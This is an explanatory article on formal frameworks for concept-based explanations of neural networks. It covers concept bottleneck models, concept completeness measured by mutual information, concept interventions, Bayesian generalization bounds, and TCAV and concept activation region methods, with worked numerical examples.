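# Formal frameworks for concept-based explanations in neural networks

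## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can name. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might consist of the concept "striped" and a number measuring its influence on the label. Concepts are loosely defined. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), quotes a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea".

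Concept-based explanation belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. One family of methods, concept bottleneck models, computes predictions from a layer of named concepts. The approach has grown fast, and for this family alone, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Researchers still disagree about what makes a set of concepts an explanation, and they have built several mathematical frameworks that answer the question differently.

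### Why important pixels may not be enough

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Many of these maps use derivatives to measure how much the score of a class would change if a given pixel changed slightly. The map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch over an animal's flank could mean that the network is sensitive to stripes, fur, a colour or the outline of the body. According to *MACE* (2020), which presents a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, saliency maps also tend to highlight almost the entire object and look nearly the same for the predicted class as for any other.

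*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty of interpreting a neural network as a mismatch between two spaces. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in concepts such as "curly" or "striped". The paper treats an interpretation as a function from the network's space to the human one.

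The researchers also tested how well saliency maps show people what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they removed the captions and checked whether accuracy held up. Fifty online workers then used saliency maps from two of these networks to rate how important the picture and the caption had been. Workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment is small and covers two saliency methods. It also did not test whether people do better with concepts, because the researchers compared their own concept scores with the known answer and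 did not show them to the workers.

The benefit of naming concepts is easiest to see when a network makes an error. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that labelled an ox "dalmatian". The method attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted", which helps explain the mistake in a way that a heat map over the animal's body would not. It also marks where in the image the concept appears. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) likewise draws a separate saliency map for each concept, so an explanation can combine concepts with heat maps.

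Concepts do not automatically help people predict what a network will do. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 465 people to study a classifier's decisions with or without explanations, then predict its output on new images. They divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. On a husky-or-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, saliency maps scored 0.92, and two established concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, scored 1.01 and 0.89. The researchers' own method scored 1.25. It accepts an image region as evidence for an internal feature only if blurring the region switches the feature off. On a task about the classifier's failures, no method beat having no explanation. Recognisable concepts seem to be of little use to people unless someone has also established that the network depends on them.

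### Two links and their notation

Any framework for concept-based explanation has to describe how concepts arise from the input and how the prediction depends on the concepts. For example, a classifier could use the concepts "round" and "small", but not colour, to predict whether the fruit in a photograph is an apple. This example is adapted from one in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026).

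| Symbol | Meaning | In the fruit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | an input and its true label | a photograph; "apple" or "not apple" |
| f = g∘h | the network, which applies h and then g | the whole path from photograph to answer |
| z = h(x) | the latent representation at some inner layer | a list of activations |
| c = (c₁, …, c_k) | the true concepts | whether the fruit really is round, and really is small |
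| E | the concept encoder, which works from x or from z | the part that estimates roundness and smallness |
| ĉ | the concept representations that E produces | for instance 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small" |
| q | the label predictor, which works from ĉ | the rule that turns the two estimates into an answer |

This section follows *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) in splitting the network into g and h and defining a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate the degree to which it is present. The representation ĉᵢ of a concept may be this score or a longer vector from which another function computes the score. Capital letters X, Z, C and Y denote the same quantities as random variables when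 inputs are drawn from a population. The original papers differ in notation, with some using g for the concept encoder and many using f for the label predictor alone.

If q multiplies the two scores, a photograph with 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small" receives 0.27 for "apple". If the fruit is small, the low score for "small" is an error in the link from input to concept. If both scores are right and the answer is still wrong, the error is in the link from concept to task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) has a measure for each: concept fidelity is how closely the predicted concepts match the true ones, and task fidelity is how closely the predicted label matches the true label.

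An encoder can correctly predict whether a concept is present by using something else in the picture, so a good score on concept fidelity does not establish the first link. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) drew saliency maps for single concepts in photographs of birds, and some of the maps for a concept about the bird's breast highlighted pixels outside the breast. The same seems to happen in networks trained explicitly to recognise concepts.

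Poeta and colleagues distinguish three forms of explanation that a user can receive: a relation between concepts and a class ("round and small, therefore apple"), an association between a concept and a unit of the network, and a visualisation of the input features that represent a concept. The formal frameworks deal mainly with relations between concepts and classes.

### Where the concepts sit and where they come from

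Some networks use concepts by design. In the pure case, the network has a layer of concept representations ĉ, and the label predictor q takes only that layer as input, so f(x) = q(ĉ). A post-hoc method is applied to a trained network and leaves it unchanged. The method's encoder extracts concepts from the latent representation z, while the network still computes its prediction as g(z), without using ĉ.

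In a post-hoc explanation, the link from concept to task is a hypothesis about the network that can be false, whereas a network designed to use concepts has that link by construction. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report the common objection that a classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations may pick up a mere correlation, relying on features the network doesn't use. The case for post-hoc methods is largely practical. Kim and colleagues point out that restricting oneself to inherently interpretable models is a burden for anyone who already has a model that performs well. Their method also lets the user ask about concepts that nobody had in mind during training.

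Concepts also differ in their origin. For annotated concepts, a person fixes the vocabulary in advance, and people or another model then label examples. The original concept bottleneck model needs labels for every concept on every training image, whereas Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on "arms". For discovered concepts, an algorithm searches for recurring patterns in the activations, and a person then inspects typical images and tries to name what they share. Discovery can turn up a property that no one thought to annotate, but that property may not have a name.

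Concepts can be built into a network or identified after training, in either case with or without labels. A fruit classifier might have a built-in layer that learned "round" and "small" from labels, or one that learned typical fruit parts without them. An engineer with a trained classifier could test it with labelled pictures of round things, or cluster its activations and notice that one cluster consists of round fruit.

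### When a set of concepts is complete

Whether "round" and "small" are enough to recognise an apple depends on which other fruit the classifier will receive as input. Suppose it receives four kinds equally often, and all the apples are red.

| Fruit | Round | Small | Red | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermelon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

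Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty about a variable Y is measured by its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Before anyone looks at the fruit, the chance of an apple is one in four, so the entropy of the label is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits.

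Now someone learns whether the fruit is round and whether it is small. For watermelons and strawberries, half of all cases, this settles the matter and the remaining entropy is 0. In the other half the fruit is round and small, an apple and an orange are equally likely, and 1 bit remains. The average is H(Y|C) = 0.50 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

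Conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C), is what the input would still reveal about the label to someone who already knows the concepts. A clear photograph identifies the fruit, so here it would remove all of the remaining 0.50 bits. A set of concepts is complete for a task when nothing remains to be removed:

I(Y;X|C) = 0.

Together, "round" and "small" fall short of this condition by half a bit. Adding "red" meets it, because only the apple is round, small and red. "Red" alone would not be enough, since strawberries are also red.

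The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given C, a standard fact that *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) states for any number of variables. Knab and colleagues write the assumption behind concept bottleneck models in this form, as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input provides no further information about the label. When the input determines the concept values, as it does here, the information it provides about the label is the sum of the part that the concepts capture and the part that they miss: I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C), or 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50 bits. No label predictor can recover the missing 0.50 bits from the true values of "round" and "small".

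Accuracy is different from the amount of information concepts carry about a label. The concepts "round" and "small" carry 0.31 bits of information about whether a fruit is an apple, but no rule over them classifies more than three quarters of the fruit correctly. The rule "round and small means apple" reaches that accuracy, and so does a classifier that always outputs "not apple".

Completeness in this sense depends on the true concepts, the inputs and the labels, but not on any network. If the oranges disappeared from the population, "round" and "small" would become complete without any change to the classifier. Some authors instead define completeness using the model's output in place of the true label. Kůr and colleagues, for example, ask whether the concept representations retain enough information to recover f(x). A set of concepts can meet one definition but not the other. If a network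 calls every small round fruit an apple, "round" and "small" are complete for its output, including its mistakes, but incomplete for the task. Authors also differ in how they measure the shortfall when a set is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a later task will need. A set without "scales", for example, will do badly on reptiles. Generating concepts automatically does not solve the problem. Models built this way still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that their concept sets lack information present in the input. According to Knab and colleagues, a network that has to predict through an incomplete set either loses the missing information, and with it accuracy, or carries that information inside its concept representations,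 which makes them harder to interpret.

Completeness concerns only the amount of information, and the frameworks differ on what makes something an explanation. In the work that Knab and colleagues survey, the prediction must pass through the concepts, while Kůr and colleagues study concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct the network's latent state. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) requires that the model reason as its user does, and research on identifiability examines whether the learned concepts are the true hidden variables behind the data.

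## Concepts as a layer that the prediction must pass through

The best argument for concept bottleneck models starts from the fact that post-hoc explanations may name concepts that the trained network does not use, or does not even hold in a form that is easy to recover. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes, simple models that estimate a concept from a network's activations, on ordinary networks that had learned without concept labels. On photographs of birds, the probes got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for networks with a built-in concept layer. Even an accurate probe does not show how to change one concept in the activations and nothing else, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction. With a concept layer, a user can overwrite the value of a concept such as "round", recompute the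 prediction and see whether it changes.

The argument is most convincing where a profession already has a vocabulary. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, so they can check and correct a network that grades x-rays through the same findings. Systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals through predicted attributes, but neural networks trained directly on the final label soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues asked whether a modern network could have the concept layer without losing accuracy.

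### Two losses and three ways to train

With its encoder written out, the model is

f(x) = q(E(x)).

Its training data are triples of an input x⁽ⁱ⁾, its true concepts c⁽ⁱ⁾ and its label y⁽ⁱ⁾. Two losses measure the errors in the two links:

concept loss: L_C = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ_C(Eⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾), cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

task loss: L_Y = Σᵢ ℓ_Y(q(E(x⁽ⁱ⁾)), y⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here the losses ℓ_C and ℓ_Y penalise the distance between predicted and true values. The loss is squared error for graded quantities and cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most, for categories. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising these losses.

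- Independent training fits E by minimising L_C. Separately, it fits q to the true concepts, by minimising Σᵢ ℓ_Y(q(c⁽ⁱ⁾), y⁽ⁱ⁾). The two parts meet only at test time, when q receives E(x) in place of c.
- Sequential training fits E in the same way and then holds it fixed. It fits q to the encoder's outputs, by minimising L_Y over q alone.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising L_Y + βL_C for some positive weight β.

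Suppose the encoder E tends to give small fruit a score of only 0.3 for "small" in close-up photographs. After independent training, q treats 0.3 as weak evidence that the fruit is small, because it was trained only on true concept values. Sequential training fits q to the encoder's outputs, so q can learn to treat 0.3 as a fairly good sign of a small fruit. In joint training, the task loss also changes E, so the score for "small" can drift towards whatever helps to recognise apples. The weight β limits this drift. As β approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only on the task loss, and as β grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

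### The experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten graded clinical findings as concepts. The other was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee results are root mean square errors, so lower is better throughout.

| Model | Knee: error in grade | Birds: species wrong | Birds: concepts wrong |
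|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (by linear probe) |

On the knee data, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, the concept layer raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by almost 7 with sequential training. Another network predicted the bird concepts as extra outputs alongside the species. It got only 16.2% of the species wrong, the lowest error of all the models, but its concepts explain little. The species prediction does not pass through them, so overwriting a concept does not change the predicted species.

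The researchers also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds among the species for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test images, while the independent and joint bottlenecks each did so in 48.2%. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of it.

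The bird results look weaker today than they did in 2020. A single crowdworker had annotated each photograph, and Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing these annotations with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow counts as showing black wings, even if the wings are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original annotations for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. An encoder that relied on what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the voted labels. The 2020 models scored about 97%, which an encoder can reach only by filling in attributes typical of the species.

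Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original annotations without the photographs. The best of them identified 37.5% of the species correctly, compared with 80% for the 2020 joint model. The lower figure is a rough reference rather than an upper limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a photograph can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, the gap is large enough that the bird experiment cannot establish that the accuracy came from the named attributes. This objection does not apply to the knee experiment, because its concept labels describe individual x-rays.

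### One number or many for each concept

Later models use more numbers to represent each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga describes most of them with one general form, in which the encoder produces k concept representations of m numbers each, and a scoring function s turns them into k scores between 0 and 1. The concept loss compares the scores with the true concepts, while the label predictor receives all k × m numbers. The main versions differ in m and s.

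| Version | Numbers per concept | Scoring function | What q receives if "round" scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | leaves the number as it is | 0.9 |
| Logit | 1 | s(ĉ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ĉ)) | 2.20 |
| Embedding | m | learned from the data | a vector of m numbers |

A logit is a score between 0 and 1 mapped onto the entire number line. Koh and colleagues used logits for the sequential and joint bird models because networks learn more easily from them. When a sigmoid layer mapped the logits back to between 0 and 1, the joint model's error rate in identifying species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

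*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known embedding version. For each concept, its network computes two vectors from the input, one representing the concept's presence and the other its absence.

1. A neural network turns the input x into a latent representation z.
2. For concept i, two small layers turn z into the vectors ĉᵢ⁺ (present) and ĉᵢ⁻ (absent).
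3. The scoring function takes both vectors and gives the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present.
4. The representation of the concept is the mixture ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻.

If "small" has a score of 0.3 and its two vectors for this photograph are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the mixture is 0.3 × (2, 1) + 0.7 × (0, 3) = (0.6, 2.4). The network joins the mixtures for all concepts into one long vector and passes it to a linear label predictor.

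Representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number helps when the concepts are incomplete. On photographs of celebrities, with six concepts for 256 classes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an accuracy 5% above that of a comparable network without concepts. On an artificial task, accuracy was up to 45% higher than that of bottlenecks with one number per concept. The vectors make these gains possible because they are designed to leak information about the input beyond the concept's value.

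### Setting a concept by hand

To intervene on a concept, a user chooses a value v, replaces the concept's representation with one whose score is v, leaves the other concepts unchanged and recomputes the prediction. The photograph in the earlier example scored 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and the label predictor multiplied the two to give a score of 0.27 for "apple".

A user who can see that the fruit is small sets "small" to its true value of 1, and the score rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the user also corrects "round" to 1, the score becomes 1. Such corrections require someone who knows the true values, and they show how much that person's help improves the predictions.

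The user could also set "round" to 0 while looking at a round fruit. The score drops to 0 × 0.3 = 0, which gives the explanation that the model would have ruled out an apple if it had not detected roundness. Setting a concept to an arbitrary value shows how the label predictor uses it and does not require knowing its true value. However, some combinations of values never occur. Each of the four fruits in the earlier example is round, small or both, so the training data do not determine what q should output when a user sets both concepts to 0.

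Both kinds of intervention act on the model, not on the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade for a patient more accurate, but reducing the patient's actual swelling would not treat the arthritis.

To test correction, they replaced predicted concepts with true ones on the test data. In the knee task, correcting just two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had a slightly higher error than the other two models before any correction and the lowest error once all ten findings were correct. This is expected, because its label predictor was trained on true values. A joint model with too small a weight on the concept loss (β = 0.01, compared with β = 1 in the main knee model) became slightly worse when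 given the true concept values. Its own concept values had drifted so far from the true ones that its label predictor no longer worked as well with the true ones.

How a concept is corrected also depends on whether the model represents it as a sigmoid score or a logit. A sigmoid score can be set to 1 directly, but the logit would have to be infinite to produce that score. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for a concept that is present, and to the 5th for one that is absent. They suspected that this workaround partly explained why corrections helped the sequential and joint bird models less. The joint model with a sigmoid layer was less accurate before corrections but responded better to them. For the birds, they also corrected related attributes together, because a person who sees that a wing is red also learns that it is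 not black.

In a concept embedding model, setting "small" to 1 replaces the mixture (0.6, 2.4) with the "present" vector (2, 1). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the network for such interventions by making them at random during training, each concept with a probability of one in four. Without this preparation, interventions helped noticeably less. Because the "present" vector is itself computed from the photograph, two photographs may still get different predictions after a user has set every concept to the same values in both, whereas a sigmoid model must then give them the same prediction.

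### What the design takes for granted

Concept bottleneck models assume that annotations exist for the concepts, that the concepts are complete, and that the label predictor is simple enough to understand.

The need for annotations limits which concepts can be used. The knee data came with 18 clinical findings, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because for each one at least 95% of the training x-rays had the same value. That left too few positive examples to learn from, and including these findings made the predicted grades less accurate. But a doctor may need to see a rare finding in an explanation.

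Concepts are complete when I(Y;X|C) = 0, as given earlier, and whether this holds can depend on the annotation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the 112 bird attributes as a complete description of the task, while Saralajew and colleagues call the same dataset incomplete. Each description is right for one set of labels. After the majority vote, every species has its own combination of attributes, so the combination identifies the species and the photograph adds no further information about it. The original annotations vary from image to image and do not identify most species. Completeness achieved by voting is of little use for finding out what the model detected in a particular photograph.

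A linear label predictor is readable because it multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, so each concept's contribution to a class is a single number. The bird models of 2020 had such a predictor, but the knee models used a small three-layer neural network. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a linear predictor, the accuracy before any correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, and they could not say why. Embeddings make even a linear predictor harder to read. In one bird experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each of the 28 concepts was represented by 16 numbers, so the linear predictor had 448 inputs, and the influence of "white wings" on a species was spread over 16 weights.

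### What concept labels do to the parameters

Concept labels also affect which parameter settings a network can end up with. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, worked this out for a case simple enough to solve exactly, a network with three layers and no nonlinear functions. It has N inputs, k concepts and M outputs. A matrix B turns inputs into concepts and a matrix A turns concepts into outputs, so apart from random noise

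c = Bx and y = ABx.

An ordinary network of this shape learns only from y, so the data determine the product AB but not the individual factors A and B. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, A and B are single numbers a and b. If the true values are a = 2 and b = 3, then a = 1 and b = 6 fit just as well, as does any other pair whose product is 6. Labels for the concept fix b at 3, so a must be 2.

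The general argument has the same two steps. An optimal bottleneck must satisfy B = B₀ and AB = A₀B₀, where B₀ and A₀ are the true matrices, and Hayashi and Sawada conclude that A = A₀. This conclusion requires that no concept be a linear combination of the others, a condition their theorem does not state. It follows from this condition that there can be no more concepts than inputs. If "large" is the opposite of "small", for instance, the predictor can shift weight from one to the other without changing any output.

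To connect the number of optimal settings with the error, Hayashi and Sawada use a quantity called the real log canonical threshold, λ. Let D(w) measure how far the predictions at parameter setting w are from the true distribution, with 0 for an optimal setting. Let V(t) be the volume of all settings with D(w) below t. As t shrinks towards 0, so does the volume, and λ is the rate:

λ = lim log V(t) / log t.

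The good settings in the one-unit bottleneck form an ellipse around the point (2, 3). Its width and height are each proportional to √t, so its area is proportional to t and λ = 1. In the ordinary network, the good settings form a strip along the curve ab = 6. Only the strip's width shrinks with t, in proportion to √t, so its area is also proportional to √t and λ = ½.

The threshold matters because it governs how fast a model learns. In Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data, the expected error on new cases after n examples is

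λ/n + smaller terms.

With 100 examples, the leading term is 0.01 for the bottleneck and 0.005 for the ordinary network. When a model has a single optimal setting, λ is half its number of parameters, so λ = (M + N)k/2 for the linear bottleneck. Hayashi and Sawada also analysed a network that predicts the concepts as extra outputs, and found that it has many optimal settings, as an ordinary network does.

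The error here covers everything a model predicts, and the bottleneck predicts the concept as well as the label. In the one-unit case, the label contributes 0.005 to the error in both networks, and the concept adds another 0.005 in the bottleneck. The bottleneck's total error is therefore twice as large even though its label error is the same.

The same caution applies to a partial bottleneck, where only some of the middle units have concept labels and the rest are free. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, proved that its λ is at most the λ of an ordinary network containing just the free units, plus (M + N)/2 for each labelled concept. This bound never exceeds the λ of the full bottleneck, and they conclude that the partial version generalises better. For a linear fruit model with four inputs, one output and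 three middle units ("round", "small" and "red"), their formulas give the following values.

| Network | What it predicts | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the label | 2 |
| Partial bottleneck, "red" unlabelled | the label, "round" and "small" | at most 7 |
| Full bottleneck | the label and all three concepts | 7.5 |

The partial bottleneck has the lower total, but it does not have to predict "red", and Hayashi and Sawada note that the two models observe different numbers of concepts. A fairer comparison requires both to predict "red". In this example, the data determine twelve coefficients for the partial bottleneck, four for the label and four for each of the two labelled concepts, and the exact value is half that number, 6. A separate linear model for "red" adds 2. The total of 8 is higher than the full bottleneck's 7.5, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better labels from annotating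 fewer concepts.

Koh and colleagues had compared the error in the label alone, and their result favours the bottleneck. They also assumed a linear world, with d inputs and k concepts, random noise of variance σ_C² in each concept and σ_Y² in the label. They then compared an independently trained bottleneck with a direct regression from input to label. As the number of examples grows, the ratio of the bottleneck's avoidable error to that of the direct regression is at most

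((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 100 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 9 and σ_C² = 1, this ratio is (0.9 + 1)/10 = 0.19, so the bottleneck model has less than a fifth of the avoidable error of a model without the bottleneck. The advantage comes from learning the noisy link to the label from 10 concepts instead of 100 inputs. It shrinks as the concept labels become noisier, and the calculation assumes that the concepts are complete.

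It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond linear networks. The optimal setting is no longer unique once the encoder has a hidden layer of its own, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. In a deep network, concept labels can at most determine the encoder's outputs, and many settings of its weights produce the same outputs. The formula λ/n also describes Bayesian averaging over a large sample, whereas engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which produces one set of weights. The analysis covers joint training and extends easily to independent training, but the sequential case remains open. Hayashi and Sawada see the most direct application in transfer learning, where an engineer freezes a large trained network and fits a linear bottleneck to its features. The theory then applies to the new part, with the features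 as inputs, provided that the concepts and the label are linear functions of those features.

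## Concepts as directions found in a trained network

Researchers who train a network on a problem they do not yet understand may have no list of concepts to build into it, and may want to study the network to find out what it has learned. *Concept Activation Regions* gives an example from medicine, a small network trained on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to spread. The network never received the grades, but its inputs included the two tissue scores from which doctors compute them. Classifiers applied to its last hidden layer detected each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. Because the grade can be computed from the inputs, this is limited evidence that the network discovered the concept itself.

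Looking for concepts after training can also help explain a network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its predictions of the mild grade were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more advanced grade, and it often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

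In both studies, a linear classifier separated inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The classifier's boundary is flat, so it defines a direction in activation space.

### Computing a TCAV score

To find a direction for "round", an analyst collects pictures of round things and some random pictures, and runs them all through the network up to a chosen layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier to the activations, with weights w and a constant b such that w·z + b is positive for the round things and negative for the random pictures. The concept activation vector is w scaled to length 1:

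v = w/‖w‖.

It is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the round examples.

Suppose the layer has only two activations. Two round objects produce (5, 3) and (4, 5), and two random pictures produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). A support vector machine keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, so it places the boundary halfway between (5, 3) and (1, 0). The difference between these two points is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6).

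The next step measures how the score of a class changes when z moves slightly along v. If g is the score for "apple", this directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇g(z)·v.

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. Suppose the rest of the network computes g(z) = z₁z₂ − z₂², whose gradient is (z₂, z₁ − 2z₂). Four photographs of apples then give the following values.

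| Activations z | Gradient of the apple score | S for v = (0.8, 0.6) | S for v = (0.753, 0.659) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (3, −1) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| (4, 4) | (4, −4) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −5) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| (2, 4) | (4, −6) | −0.4 | −0.9 |

With the vector from the support vector machine, three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of these values, so a concept that raised every apple's score by a negligible amount would have a TCAV score of 1.

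The last column uses another common method of finding the direction, which subtracts the average activations for the random pictures from the average for the round objects and scales the result to length 1. The two vectors are nearly the same, but the third photograph's value changes sign and the TCAV score drops to 0.5, which indicates no consistent influence.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that borderline inputs make the TCAV score vary with the choice of random examples. With N random examples, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N. The variance of the score often stops falling, because the sensitivity of borderline inputs to the concept keeps changing sign however precise the vector becomes. Averaging over s independent runs reduces the score's variance in proportion to 1/s, so they recommend several runs with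 a modest number of random examples each. Kim and colleagues had already repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer of an image classifier, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

Researchers disagree about how much the method of finding the vector matters. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different methods give very similar vectors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares classifier weights with differences of means for 150 classifiers on two language models. It finds a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Classifier weights are chosen to best separate two groups, while the difference of means is the average difference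 between them, so the two vectors can point in different directions when activations are correlated. If they differ this much, a TCAV score computed from classifier weights measures the network's response to a change unlike the one the concept usually produces.

The best evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses comes from the captioned pictures described earlier. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, both were high throughout. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) add in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people who received TCAV scores almost always identified what the network relied on, but the original TCAV paper describes only tasks with saliency maps.

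### From directions to regions

A concept activation vector requires linear separability, meaning that some w and b satisfy

w·z + b > 0 for every example with the concept, and w·z + b < 0 for every example without it.

A network that separates its classes linearly may not separate a concept linearly. *Concept Activation Regions* illustrates this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose their activations lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A line w·x + b = 0 with the striped animals on its positive side and the plain ones on its negative side would have to satisfy both 2b > 0, from adding the conditions for tigers and zebras, and 2b < 0, from adding those for lions and cows.

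The paper replaces the flat boundary with a weaker requirement, that examples with and without the concept form distinct clusters. A kernel κ measures how close two points are, and the concept density at a point z compares its average closeness to the two sets of examples:

ρ(z) = average of κ(z, z′) over examples with the concept − average of κ(z, z′) over examples without it.

With κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²), the value at the tiger's corner is ½(1 + 0.000) − ½(0.018 + 0.018) = 0.48. It is also 0.48 for zebras, and −0.48 for lions and cows, so the sign of ρ identifies the striped animals. Computing ρ takes longer with more examples, so the researchers fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which needs only some of the examples. They define the concept activation region as the set of points that the classifier assigns to the concept.

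A curved boundary has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so the paper also replaces the TCAV score with the TCAR score, which is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the region. The researchers compared both scores with the share of images in each class that have the concept according to human annotations. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

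This comparison favours TCAR by design. A TCAR score measures how often the network represents a concept in images of a class, and it does not depend on g, the part of the network after the chosen layer. If every apple photograph showed a leaf and g ignored leaves, "leaf" could still score 1 on TCAR. A TCAV score measures how the output responds to a concept, so it need not match how common the concept is. The regions are better at detecting concepts, but they do not show whether the prediction depends on those concepts.

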